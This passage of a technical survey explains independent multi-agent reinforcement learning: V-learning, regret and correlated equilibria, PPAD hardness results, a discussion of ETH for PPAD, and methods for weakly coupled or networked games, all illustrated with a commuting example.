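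*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies players who do not see the full state. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) assumes that the players' states evolve independently of one another, instead of assuming a potential.

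## V-learning and the limits of learning in general games

Most Markov games have no potential, so the guarantees for Markov potential games do not cover them. With V-learning, independent players can still learn a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) in any Markov game with finitely many states and actions, and the number of episodes they need grows at most logarithmically with the number of players. V-learning requires the players to share random numbers after they finish learning. They cannot instead rely on the policies they used while learning, because in some games no efficient algorithm is likely to give every player low regret.

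### From low regret to a CCE

In a game with one state, the link between regret and CCEs follows directly from the definitions. Suppose the players have played T rounds, with the joint action aᵗ in round t. Player i's average regret is at most ε if, for every alternative action a′ᵢ,

(1/T) Σₜ [Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵗ)] ≤ ε.

If all players repeat what they did in a round drawn at random from the T rounds, the left-hand side is player i's average gain from ignoring the draw and always playing a′ᵢ. If the inequality holds for every player, the resulting distribution over joint actions is a CCE up to an error of ε.

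Each player can keep its regret low by running an adversarial bandit algorithm. "Bandit" means that the player learns only the reward of the action it chose, and "adversarial" means that the guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, even one an opponent picks to do harm. Multiplicative weights becomes such an algorithm if the player estimates the losses it did not see. The player divides the loss of the chosen action by the probability of choosing it, and records zero for the others. If Ruth crosses with probability 1/4 and suffers a loss of 0.6, she records 2.4 for crossing. She crosses on only a quarter of mornings, so the estimate is correct on average. With A actions, her average regret falls to ε after about A log A / ε² rounds, however many other drivers there are.

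In principle, the same method works in a Markov game if each player treats a complete policy as a single action. But the number of policies is exponential, as Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) point out in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*. If Ruth plans for five working days, with the bridge open or under repair on each, she has 2^10, or 1,024, policies that don't randomise. With 100 states, ten steps and ten actions, a player has 10^1000 such policies.

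### How V-learning works

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this explosion by giving each player a separate bandit algorithm for every state and step. The players go through episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. They all see the state, but each sees only its own actions and rewards. For each state s and step h, a player stores one value V_h(s), a count of its visits so far, and the probability of choosing each action.

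After receiving the reward r and reaching the state s′, the player first updates the value:

V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t],

where t is the number of visits to s at step h, and α_t = (H+1)/(H+t). The player then gives the bandit algorithm for that state and step the loss

[H − r − V_{h+1}(s′)] / H,

and the algorithm adjusts the action probabilities.

Suppose Ruth's episode is a working week, so H = 5, and her reward for a trip is 1 minus its length in minutes divided by 50. On a Monday when the bridge is open, she crosses, meets Omar and takes 40 minutes, which earns her 0.2. The bridge is open again on Tuesday, and her value for that situation is 1.6, so her total is 1.8. If this was her 45th open Monday, α_t is 6/50, or 0.12. Without the bonus β_t, a stored value of 2.0 would fall to 1.976. The bandit algorithm receives a loss of (5 − 1.8)/5 = 0.64. If the bridge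 had been empty, the loss would have been 0.56.

The bonus encourages exploration. Each value starts at the highest total a player could still earn, and β_t shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so rarely visited states keep high estimated values until the players have visited them more. V-learning therefore does not need the block method's assumption that players reach every state with at least some minimum probability.

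V-learning's advantage over independent Q-learning is that its bandit algorithm's regret guarantee holds even if Omar changes his policy on every visit, whereas the convergence proof for Q-learning requires his policy to stay fixed. An independent Q-learner also stores a small table, so V-learning has no advantage in memory.

The value update must also account for changes in V_{h+1}(s′), which was less accurate on early visits than on recent ones. A plain average would always give half the weight to the first half of the visits. With H = 10, V-learning's rates give that half only about 1/2,000 of the weight after many visits, and give the most recent tenth 69 percent. Old errors therefore fade quickly, but the player still averages over enough visits to reduce noise.

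### Correlated equilibria and the number of episodes

V-learning can also find a correlated equilibrium (CE), which is stricter than a CCE. In a CE, no player gains by changing its action even after learning which action the joint policy has assigned to it. A CCE only requires that no player gains by ignoring its assignments altogether.

CE and CCE coincide when there is one state and each player has two actions, so suppose there is also a forest road that always takes 35 minutes. On 80 percent of mornings, the radio station sends one driver over the bridge and the other along the river, choosing who gets the bridge by coin toss. On the other 20 percent, it sends both through the forest. Ruth averages 27 minutes if she follows the announcements. If she always took the bridge, she would meet Omar there on 40 percent of mornings and average 28 minutes. Always taking the river road would average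 30 minutes, and always taking the forest road 35. The announcements are therefore a CCE. They are not a CE, because when Ruth hears "forest", she knows that the bridge is empty and would take her 20 minutes.

To learn a CE, the players use bandit algorithms with low swap regret. Swap regret measures how much more a player would have earned by consistently replacing one action with another, such as crossing every time it took the forest road. Controlling swap regret increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of A.

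The table shows how the number of episodes grows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the largest number of actions any player has, and ΠAᵢ is the product of the players' numbers of actions. The centralised rates come from earlier work that Jin and colleagues cite.

| Goal | V-learning | Centralised learning |
|---|---|---|
| CCE, any number of players | H⁵SA/ε² | H⁴S² ΠAᵢ/ε² |
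| CE, any number of players | H⁵SA²/ε² | H⁴S² ΠAᵢ/ε² |
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | H⁵SA/ε² | H³SA₁A₂/ε² |

For a game with ten players, ten actions per player, 100 states and ten steps per episode, the formula for a CCE gives 10^8 episodes for V-learning and 10^18 for the centralised method when ε is 1, a tenth of the highest possible return. An eleventh player with ten actions would multiply the centralised figure by ten and leave the V-learning figure unchanged, provided that the number of states does not grow.

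With few players, the centralised method can need less data. In a two-player zero-sum game where both players have A actions, V-learning has the better rate only if A exceeds H², which is 100 for episodes of ten steps. Part of V-learning's disadvantage at smaller A may come from the analysis, because the best known lower bound, H³SA/ε², is smaller than V-learning's rate by a factor of H².

### Repeating the same past

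The players' latest policies may not form an equilibrium when learning ends. The coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a mixture of the policies they used at different times, and the players need a shared source of randomness to reproduce it.

The players start by drawing one of the K past episodes. In the first state, they draw one of their visits to that state at that step up to the drawn episode, using the weights from the value update. Each player then chooses an action using its own policy from that visit. In the next state, they draw again in the same way, from visits up to the episode containing the visit they just drew. They repeat this until the current episode ends.

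V_h(s) averages the rewards and next-step values from past visits to s, and those next-step values were themselves averages over earlier visits. The draws select visits in the same proportions, so the players receive the returns that their value estimates describe.

All players must draw the same visits, although each chooses its own action privately. They can agree on a random seed beforehand, and they all see the same states, so they don't need to exchange messages while acting. But each player must store its old policies. With 10^8 episodes of ten steps, and ten actions to choose from at each step, that is 10^10 probabilities per player, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

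If Ruth and Omar drew separately from the record with the forest road, each would cross on 40 percent of mornings, take the river on 40 percent and the forest on 20 percent. Ruth would average 30.2 minutes, but she could reduce this to 28 by always crossing. The separate draws are therefore not an equilibrium of any kind, even though the common draw is a CCE. In two-player zero-sum games, however, each player's part of a CCE remains an equilibrium strategy when the players draw separately.

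### Large state spaces

V-learning keeps a separate bandit algorithm for each state, so it cannot handle games with too many states to visit. In 2023, two groups replaced the per-state tables with functions of a limited number of features. In *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, Cui, Zhang and Du assume that each player's averaged Q-value is a weighted sum of features of the state and that player's own action. In traffic, the features might include the length of the queue on each nearby road. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of features each player uses, and does not grow with the number of states or joint actions.

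Sharing weights between states creates a new difficulty, because what Ruth learns on a busy Monday also changes her estimates for quiet Fridays, and her old data come from times when the other drivers behaved differently. Cui and colleagues therefore have the players replay earlier policies to collect new data for their estimates. Wang, Liu and colleagues use the same idea in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, where they call the algorithm V-learning with policy replay.

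Both methods produce policies that depend only on the current state and step, so the players no longer have to retrace their history through nested draws. They still need a common random source if the equilibrium is correlated. Both methods also reduce the number of samples needed for such policies in games with small tables from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², which is a factor of 100 for an error ε of 0.01.

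The assumption about features is demanding, because the weighted sum must be accurate for the many policies that the other players might use while learning. If Ruth's features leave out a road that Omar sometimes takes, no weighted sum of them may match her averaged Q-values. These theorems do not cover features learned by a neural network.

### Why learning may miss Nash equilibria

Researchers settle for a CCE in general games, although it is a weaker goal than a Nash equilibrium, partly because of Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 impossibility theorem for uncoupled dynamics. The theorem concerns players who adjust their probabilities smoothly and without random experiments.

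On a single morning with two roads, if Omar crosses half the time, both roads take Ruth 30 minutes on average, so any probability of crossing is a best reply for her. Omar may also be playing a best reply, depending on his payoffs. If he is, the two are at an equilibrium, and a rule that finds equilibria must leave them there. Ruth's updates don't use his payoffs, so her rule must keep her probability unchanged whenever he crosses half the time, whether hers is 40 percent or 60 percent.

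But with other payoffs for Omar, the only equilibrium may require Ruth to cross exactly half the time. Her rule works the same way whatever Omar's payoffs are, so it does not pull her back to 50 percent if she is slightly off. When this is true of every player, their adjustments can carry them around the equilibrium or away from it, but cannot pull them in from every direction. The matrix of derivatives of the players' rules has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. For the players to return reliably after any small disturbance, all the eigenvalues would need negative real parts.

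The random search rules described earlier get around this theorem, but they may take an extremely long time. The second reason is that finding a Nash equilibrium, even in a two-player game with one state, is among the hardest problems in a computational class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but finding one can be like following a very long path to its end.

In the standard example, End-of-Line, two small circuits describe a huge graph, one giving each node's successor and the other its predecessor. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end. One can follow the path step by step, but it may have exponentially many nodes, and nobody knows a method that is always fast. Most researchers believe none exists, a conjecture written as PPAD ≠ P.

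Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, connect the two reasons. They prove that dynamics converging to Nash equilibria exist for all nondegenerate games, meaning games without special coincidences in the payoffs. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem if players' updates depend on one another's payoffs. But Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the steps of such dynamics cannot be computed efficiently unless P = PPAD, and they confirm this for three families of dynamics.

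### No regret during learning

Low regret leads to a CCE, and it also helps players while they are still learning. If Ruth has to get to work while she learns, she wants those trips to be nearly as fast as they would have been under the best fixed policy. V-learning's guarantee covers only the mixture that players draw from after learning.

Foster and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could guarantee low regret for every player when they all run it independently. This is easier than guaranteeing low regret against an arbitrary opponent, which was already known to be intractable in Markov games. They measured regret against all fixed policies, including those that use the history of the current episode.

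If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret in every two-player Markov game when the players' policies depend only on the current state and step. If policies may also depend on the history, the same is true for three-player games, assuming that even randomised algorithms cannot solve all PPAD problems in polynomial time. Both results hold even when the algorithm knows the game's rewards and transition probabilities.

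The third result makes no assumption about computation, but the algorithm must learn about the game by playing it. For m players, it needs at least 2^Ω(m) episodes in the worst case, a number that grows exponentially with m. If the number of players is fixed, an algorithm can estimate all the game's parameters from a polynomial number of episodes and then compute suitable policies, although the computation may be slow.

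All three results also apply to a central program that chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise separately during an episode. Letting the players exchange information between episodes would therefore not solve the problem. Potential games and two-player zero-sum games still have efficient independent methods, so not every game is hard.

### The reduction from Nash equilibria

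The proofs use the fact that if every player has low regret over T episodes, picking one of those episodes at random and playing its joint policy gives an approximate CCE. This CCE is "sparse" because it mixes only T joint policies, and in each of them the players randomise separately. A fast algorithm for low regret would therefore also find sparse CCEs quickly. Foster and colleagues show that finding sparse CCEs is at least as hard as finding Nash equilibria.

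Suppose Ruth and Omar follow the announcements with the forest road, but the radio station draws only once a week and the drivers repeat Monday's routes until Friday. A noticeboard lists the routes everyone took the day before. If Ruth ignores the noticeboard, she still can't improve on her average of 27 minutes by committing to one route. But if she follows the announcement on Monday and then reads that both drivers took the forest road, she knows Omar will be there all week. She can then cross the empty bridge from Tuesday to Friday, which saves her 60 minutes in one week out of five.

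Foster and colleagues use the same effect in their construction. They take a two-player game with one state and build a Markov game in which the players repeat it many times within an episode. Each player sees the other's past actions and can use them to predict the next one. The players' actions are correlated only because the players don't know which of the T joint policies is in use. As they learn to predict each other, this correlation loses its effect, and each player is left randomising separately.

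The deviating player can average the predictions of all T candidate policies, giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far, so it doesn't have to identify the exact policy. Measured by KL divergence, the total expected error of this average is at most log T over the whole episode. With a million candidates, log T is about 14, so over 1,400 rounds the error is at most 0.01 per round on average. The player can then choose a nearly optimal reply in most rounds.

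In a CCE, neither player can gain much from such a deviation, so both must already be playing close to best replies in most rounds. This makes it possible to extract an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original one-state game. An efficient method for finding sparse CCEs would therefore solve a problem that most researchers consider intractable.

Policies that use the history add a further complication because they allow players to make threats. Ruth might avoid the bridge because Omar would otherwise block it for the rest of the week. Such threats can sustain behaviour that would not be an equilibrium on a single morning. The construction adds a third player to deal with these threats, using techniques from work on when repeated games remain as hard as one-shot games.

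The result does not contradict V-learning, because V-learning's CCE is not sparse. Its players draw a new visit at every step, so after K episodes they can mix up to about K^H joint policies. The logarithm of this number is H log K, and dividing it by the H steps bounds the prediction error by log K per step. This bound no longer shrinks as episodes get longer, so past actions may reveal little about the next draw.

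The result does, however, apply to the policies that V-learning's players use during training, since these depend only on the state and step. Because the algorithm is also efficient, these policies cannot guarantee low regret for every player in all games if PPAD ≠ P.

### Layered learning with no shared randomness

Yorulmaz and colleagues present an algorithm that guarantees low regret without shared randomness but may need far more than a polynomial number of episodes. In the version with exact feedback, each player receives its averaged Q-values after every episode and updates its policy separately in each state. The update uses the latest Q-values as a prediction of the next ones, so the player loses little when the Q-values change slowly.

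The step sizes depend on when a decision comes in the episode. At step h, the size is proportional to T^(−α_h), where

α_h = (3(H−h) + 1) / (3H + 1).

Updates are therefore much smaller at early steps in an episode than at late ones. For a five-day week and a million episodes, Friday's updates are about 32,000 times as large as Monday's. The situations Ruth meets on Friday depend on what everyone did from Monday to Thursday. If the policies for those earlier days change slowly, how often each situation occurs also changes slowly, and Ruth can learn a good reply to it.

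After T episodes, every player's average regret is at most of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). This bound covers deviations that use the whole history of an episode. To reduce regret to ε, the players need about

(C/ε)^((3H+1)/3)

episodes, where C depends on the horizon, the number of players and the logarithm of the number of actions. With one step, the exponent is 4/3. With five it is 16/3, and with ten it is 31/3.

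Even for Ruth and Omar, the guarantee is useless in practice. With two actions, a five-day week and a good choice of the base step size, C is about 4,200. For an error of 0.5, a tenth of the highest possible weekly cost, the bound is nearly 10^21 weeks. If the players choose the base step size according to their number, C grows roughly in proportion to that number. Doubling the number of players then multiplies the bound for a five-day week by about 40. For any fixed horizon, the bound grows polynomially with the number of players, but the degree of the polynomial rises with the horizon.

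With a discount factor γ, the players can ignore everything after a large enough step L, because the discounted costs after that step sum to at most γ^L/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, 51 steps keep the ignored costs below 0.05, and 73 steps keep them below 0.005. The horizon L therefore needs to grow only as the logarithm of 1/ε. Since the horizon appears in the exponent, the number of episodes grows roughly as (1/ε)^(log(1/ε)), with further factors for the size of the game.

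This is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function. The number of episodes can still be enormous, exceeding 10^51 for a horizon of 51 and an error of 0.1, even if C is 1. Yorulmaz and colleagues obtain quasi-polynomial guarantees both for exact feedback and for players that see only the states, their own actions and their own costs. The second guarantee uses the blocks of episodes described earlier and requires every state to be reachable often enough.

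Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove a lower bound for sparse CCEs in discounted games. For any fixed discount factor and any polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, there is a polynomially small error that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve. The assumption PPAD ≠ P is too weak for this proof. If the problem were as hard as every problem in PPAD, the quasi-polynomial algorithm would solve all of those problems in quasi-polynomial time. They therefore rely on "ETH for PPAD", a stronger assumption about how long it takes to solve End-of-Line.

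### ETH for PPAD after October 2026

The name refers to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a different problem, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, with at most three variables in each condition. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the Anthropic result, which also has a formal version in the proof language Lean.

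According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute ETH. The saving is tiny at ordinary sizes. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, before taking the formula's unknown constant into account.

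ETH for PPAD is the assumption that End-of-Line takes 2^(Ω̃(n)) steps, where n is the size of the two circuits. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms save no more than this, so they do not directly contradict the assumption.

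The tilde is essential, because a version of ETH for PPAD that required a full 2^(Ω(n)) steps would have failed along with ETH. The condition "this node is another end of a path" can be written as a 3-SAT formula whose size is proportional to that of the circuits, and the new algorithms can then find such a node by fixing one variable at a time.

A somewhat faster 3-SAT algorithm, taking 2^(n^0.99) steps for example, would refute the surviving version too, because the same translation would solve End-of-Line too quickly. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990 and which rules out such algorithms. ETH for PPAD can be true only if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. Nobody has refuted either, but there is less reason for confidence in them than before October.

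Yorulmaz and colleagues' lower bound depends on ETH for PPAD, but their algorithm and its quasi-polynomial guarantee do not. A new result about Nash equilibria in games with several players also relies on this assumption. Deng and colleagues study one-state games with payoffs between 0 and 1, so an ε of 1 guarantees nothing. For two players, the best known polynomial-time algorithm achieves an ε of about 0.31. For k players, a simple method achieves 1 − 1/k, which approaches 1 as k grows.

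Deng and colleagues prove that, assuming ETH for PPAD, some deterioration of this kind is unavoidable. For any fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can always find an ε-Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the algorithm may leave, for example, 90 percent of the players with gains above ε from deviating. The time limit is generous because it is polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players.

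The construction turns a game with few players into one with more. Each player in the new game picks a sequence of joint actions from the original game and earns 1 only if its sequence survives several rounds of filtering. Few sequences survive, so the players earn little on average. Unless their choices reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original game, each player could switch to a sequence that is very likely to survive, so most players would gain a lot by deviating.

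The events of October do not affect Foster and colleagues' three results. The first two need only the weaker assumptions that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, deterministic or randomised. The third, an exponential bound on the number of episodes, needs no such assumption.

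## Games in which players affect each other weakly or locally

The hardness results for general Markov games describe the worst case, in which one player's action can change everyone else's situation. In many systems, players affect each other less. A traffic light mostly affects the next few junctions, and two charging stations may interact only through the power supply they share. Each player may then do well using only its own part of the state, without having to learn over a shared state whose size grows exponentially with the number of players.

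### The dependence level

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, measure how far a system is from one in which the players' states evolve separately. The full state s lists a local state sᵢ for each of n players. Player i sees only sᵢ, its reward depends only on sᵢ and its own action, and the team wants to maximise the sum of the rewards. In a "separable" model, the transition probabilities are a product with one factor per player:

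P̂(s′ | s, a) = P̂₁(s′₁ | s₁, a₁) × … × P̂ₙ(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ).

The dependence level E is the distance from the true probabilities P to the nearest separable model, measured at the state and joint action where the two differ most:

E = min over separable P̂ of max over s and a of TV(P(· | s, a), P̂(· | s, a)).

TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

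Suppose Ruth and Omar each have their own bridge, but one crew maintains both. If Ruth crosses her bridge, the chance that it will be under repair the next day is 10 percent when Omar stays off his and 12 percent when he uses it. Ruth's actions don't affect Omar's bridge. The nearest separable model puts the chance of repair for Ruth's bridge at 11 percent whatever Omar does, so E is 0.01.

Jin and colleagues illustrate the measure with three agents, whose states and actions are each 0 or 1. An agent earns 1 whenever its state stays the same. Agents 1 and 2 always share a state, which stays the same if they choose the same action and flips otherwise. Agent 3's next state is a coin toss, except that from state 0 it always moves to 1 if its action differs from agent 2's. A designer may merge two of the agents into one player that sees both states and chooses both actions. The paper gives a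 dependence level of 0.5 for merging agents 1 and 2, 0.75 for merging 2 and 3, and 0.875 for merging 1 and 3.

These figures are distances to models that replace each coupled state with a fair coin toss, but in two of the cases a closer model exists. When agents 1 and 2 are merged, the only remaining coupling is in agent 3's move out of state 0, where its true chance of reaching state 1 is either 50 or 100 percent. A model that always uses 75 percent is never off by more than 0.25, so E is 0.25 by the definition. A similar correction lowers the 0.875 figure to 0.75. Merging agents 1 and 2 is still the best choice.

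In 100 training runs, the players also earned more with that grouping than with the other two. The Q-learners acted at random during training, so if agent 1 learns alone, its state stays the same half the time whichever action it takes. Its record therefore gives it no reason to prefer either action.

### What a low dependence level guarantees

In the version of independent Q-learning that Jin and colleagues analyse, all players explore with fixed policies throughout training and switch to their best actions only at the end. The others' behaviour therefore doesn't change while a player learns, although states that it cannot see still influence what happens next. The total value of the final policies comes within

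ε + 8nγE / (1−γ)³

of the best that any joint policy can achieve, including that of a dispatcher who sees everything. The number of steps needed grows as 1/ε². More data reduce the first term, but the second is fixed. An independent natural policy gradient method that estimates its Q-values from play has the same rate, with a fixed error larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

The proof treats the players as if they were learning in the nearest separable model, where each of the n players solves its own problem. It then shows that, for any fixed joint policy, the total values in this model and the original differ by at most 2nγE/(1−γ)².

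This guarantee concerns the best outcome for the team, which independent Q-learners usually miss in the climbing game. The results differ because of how the team's reward is structured. If it is not a sum of separate rewards, the bound gains another error term for the reward's distance from the nearest such sum. In the climbing game, that distance is at least 19.5, which is large given that the payoffs range only from −30 to 11.

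The fixed error is large even for weak coupling. Each player's reward is between 0 and 1, so the total value is at most n/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the fixed error is 720E times this maximum, so the guarantee is trivial once E exceeds about 0.0014. Ruth and Omar's two bridges have E = 0.01, well above this threshold. The three-agent experiment used γ = 0.99, which makes the bound tens of thousands of times too large to be informative.

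The dependence level compares the probabilities of whole system states, so it can also rise with the number of players even when the coupling between individuals stays the same. With 100 separate pairs of drivers like Ruth and Omar, the best model of each pair is still off by only one percentage point, but E for the whole system is about 0.13. The guarantee on average loss per driver therefore gets worse as pairs are added, even though the pairs do not interact.

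Jin and colleagues also tested neural-network versions of both algorithms on electric-vehicle charging. The players form a tree. The top player divides the available power between two branches, the players below divide their shares further, and the stations at the bottom charge the cars. Each player's reward is the total charging progress below it. Players could pass up the tree full information about their branch, a weighted average of it, or nothing.

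With three players, all three options performed similarly and much better than a rule that divided power in proportion to the cars' charging rates. With 15 players, full information was too large to process. The policy gradient method earned about 80 percent of what an optimiser with perfect foresight achieved, whether it had averages or no information, and Q-learning with averages did better. Learning rates differed tenfold between neighbouring layers, so only players in the same layer changed at similar speeds. This probably made learning easier, apart from any effect of the weak coupling between players.

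### Influence that fades with distance

If distant players have less effect on a player than nearby ones, information about nearby players can reduce the fixed error that more data cannot remove. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study players connected by a network, such as roads that feed into one another or phones that share access points. A player's next state depends on its own state and action and on the states of its direct neighbours. The goal is to maximise the average of all players' rewards.

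Take two situations, (s, a) and (s̃, s̃'s joint action ã), that agree about everyone within κ links of player i but may differ in any way further out. The exponential decay property holds if there are constants c and ρ < 1 such that

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s̃, ã)| ≤ c ρ^(κ+1)

for every such pair of situations, every player and every distance κ.

Discounting alone guarantees this with ρ = γ. A jam that starts six junctions away takes at least six steps to reach Ruth, and by then any delay it causes her is discounted by γ⁶. The constant c is then the highest possible value, r̄/(1−γ), where r̄ is the largest reward. This decay can be slow, and with γ = 0.9 the effect takes 66 links to fall to 0.001 of c. If each player's local state also quickly stops depending on where it started, ρ is smaller. With ρ = 0.5, the effect falls to about 0.001 of c in ten links.

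A player can therefore use a Q-table that lists only the states and actions of players within κ links, and the error from ignoring the rest is at most cρ^(κ+1). The table is still exponential in the number of players within that range. Suppose each player has two states and two actions, and the decay is 0.5 per link:

| Range κ | Error, as a share of c | Table entries, players in a line | Table entries, players on a square grid |
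|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1,024 | 67 million |
| 3 | 0.063 | 16,384 | 10^15 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 3 × 10^11 | 10^109 |

Tables like these cannot achieve an error of 0.001, even when the network is a line. If every player is linked to every other, a range of one link already includes all the players.

Qu and colleagues' algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, alternates between two stages. First, all players keep their policies fixed while each estimates its shortened Q-table. Each player then takes a policy gradient step using the sum of the Q-values of everyone within κ links. If Omar is within κ links of Ruth, her update accounts for the delay she causes him, whereas an independent learner would ignore that delay.

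The players need one another's states, actions and Q-values to do this, so they are not independent learners in the strict sense. They exchange data only with players within κ links, and do not need to communicate after training. With κ = 0, the method becomes ordinary independent learning. But in that case, if discounting is the only source of decay and γ = 0.9, the property guarantees only that the error is at most 90 percent of the highest possible value.

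The players approach a stationary point, where small policy changes no longer help much, up to an error of order ρ^(κ+1). This point may be far from the best joint policy. Alfano and Rebeschini (2021), in *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the distance to the best joint policy instead. Let Cᵢⱼ be the most that a change in player j's state and action can shift the probabilities of player i's next state, and let d(i, j) be the number of links between them. Their condition is that, for some β ≥ 0 and every player i,

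Σ e^(β d(i, j)) Cᵢⱼ < 1/γ, summing over all players j.

The influence on a player's Q-values then falls by a factor of e^(−β) per link. For a decay of 0.5, influences count double in the weighted sum at one link, fourfold at two links, and so on. If players in a line have an influence of 0.6 on themselves and 0.1 on each direct neighbour, the weighted sum is 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.0, which is below the limit of 1.11 for γ = 0.9. Players may also directly influence distant players, as long as the weighted sum stays below the limit. Players' policies must depend less and less on states further away.

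If players exchange information within r links, the error from ignoring everyone else falls exponentially with r and does not depend on the number of players. But the bound also includes an approximation error that a larger r may not remove. Each player estimates, from its own action, how much better than average the current joint action is for its own reward. This also depends on its neighbours' actions, and the part that cannot be predicted from the player's own action remains as error. The guarantee of a nearly optimal team outcome is therefore strongest when neighbours' actions have little effect.

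Later work relaxes other parts of the model. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops discounting, so delayed effects count in full and players' influence on each other must be weak enough to fade. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) lets the links between players change at random, but the memory each player needs still grows exponentially with the size of its neighbourhood. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) uses function approximation to avoid storing such large tables.

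### Replacing the rest of the system with an influence model

Local structure can also reduce the computation needed to simulate the training environment. A simulator of a whole city has to compute the movement of every car, even if one traffic light sees only its own junction. In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues give each player a small simulator of its own surroundings and a neural network that predicts how the rest of the system affects those surroundings. The network predicts whether a car will enter a junction from each of its four incoming lanes, or where a warehouse robot's four neighbouring robots are.

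The prediction uses the player's own history of local states and actions. If the prediction were exact and the other players' policies were fixed, the small simulator would reproduce what the player experiences in the full one. In practice, the full simulator runs occasionally to produce training data for the prediction networks. Between these runs, the players train separately and in parallel, using independent PPO.

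Training 100 traffic lights for four million steps took less than six hours this way, against an estimated ten days or more in the full simulator. The prediction networks needed only 80,000 steps of data from the full simulator at each update. The players also performed better than those trained in the full simulator, although with 100 players the full-simulator runs stopped after a week, before they reached four million steps. Players with untrained prediction networks did badly, so the outside influences mattered.

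Updating the predictions more often didn't always help. In the traffic task with 25 players, the networks needed new data at least every million steps. In the warehouse, training them once at the start was enough, and updating them every 100,000 steps made the robots perform worse. Suau and colleagues suggest that outdated predictions keep each player's environment stable, so the player doesn't adapt to the others' temporary mistakes. Exploration phases also keep the environment stable, but here the players do change their policies and only their simulated effects on one another stay fixed.

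Under their theory, a player's best policy stays the same if the change in influence is small compared with the gap between its best and second-best actions. This condition is strict for long tasks because, with 100 steps to go, a prediction error of 0.001 can change a Q-value by about five times the largest reward. To use the method, a designer must also know which variables connect a region to the rest of the system. The full simulator is a central resource during training, although each player still updates its policy from its own simulated experience.

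### Separate dynamics with coupled rewards

In some games, players affect one another's rewards but never one another's states. For example, each radio transmitter on a shared channel has its own queue of messages, but whether a transmission is worthwhile depends on who else is transmitting. If transmissions never change other players' queues, the dependence level is zero, although the players may still have a serious coordination problem.

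*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, by Jordan and Kamgarpour, studies games with separate dynamics and partial observation. Each player sees its own actions and rewards but receives only noisy observations of its own state. The rewards at every step have a potential function. The players agree on an algorithm beforehand but exchange no information while they learn.

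With two possible observations, two actions and 100 steps, there are about 8 × 10^59 complete histories that a player's policy could depend on. Separate dynamics help because other players' actions cannot change a player's hidden states, so the player can work out the probabilities of those states, called its belief, from its own history.

The further assumption is filter stability. Suppose two histories lead to different beliefs, and the player then takes the same action and receives the same observation in both cases. Filter stability means that the distance between the two beliefs shrinks by at least a factor λ < 1. Old information therefore loses its importance, and the player can base its policy on the last m steps. In an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this changes a policy's estimated value by at most

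4H² λ^(m−1).

With H = 100 and λ = 0.5, a window of 17 steps keeps this error below 1, where the highest possible value is 100, but there are 8.6 billion possible windows of that length.

In each round of the algorithm, all players keep their policies fixed for several episodes. Each player estimates the transition probabilities and rewards for its own windows, calculates Q-values, and moves its policy partway towards the best actions. Because the original game has a potential and the window contains nearly all the relevant information, these small updates almost always increase a common potential.

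With high probability, at least one of the joint policies along the way is an ε-Nash equilibrium, even against deviations that use the full history. The cost is quasi-polynomial and does not grow exponentially with the number of players N. The required number of rounds grows as N⁴, and the number of episodes per round grows at least as N². The latter also contains the factor

(A / (βε))^(2m),

where A is the number of actions and β is the smallest probability of any observation in any state. With two actions, β = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and a window of only five steps, this factor is about 10^19.

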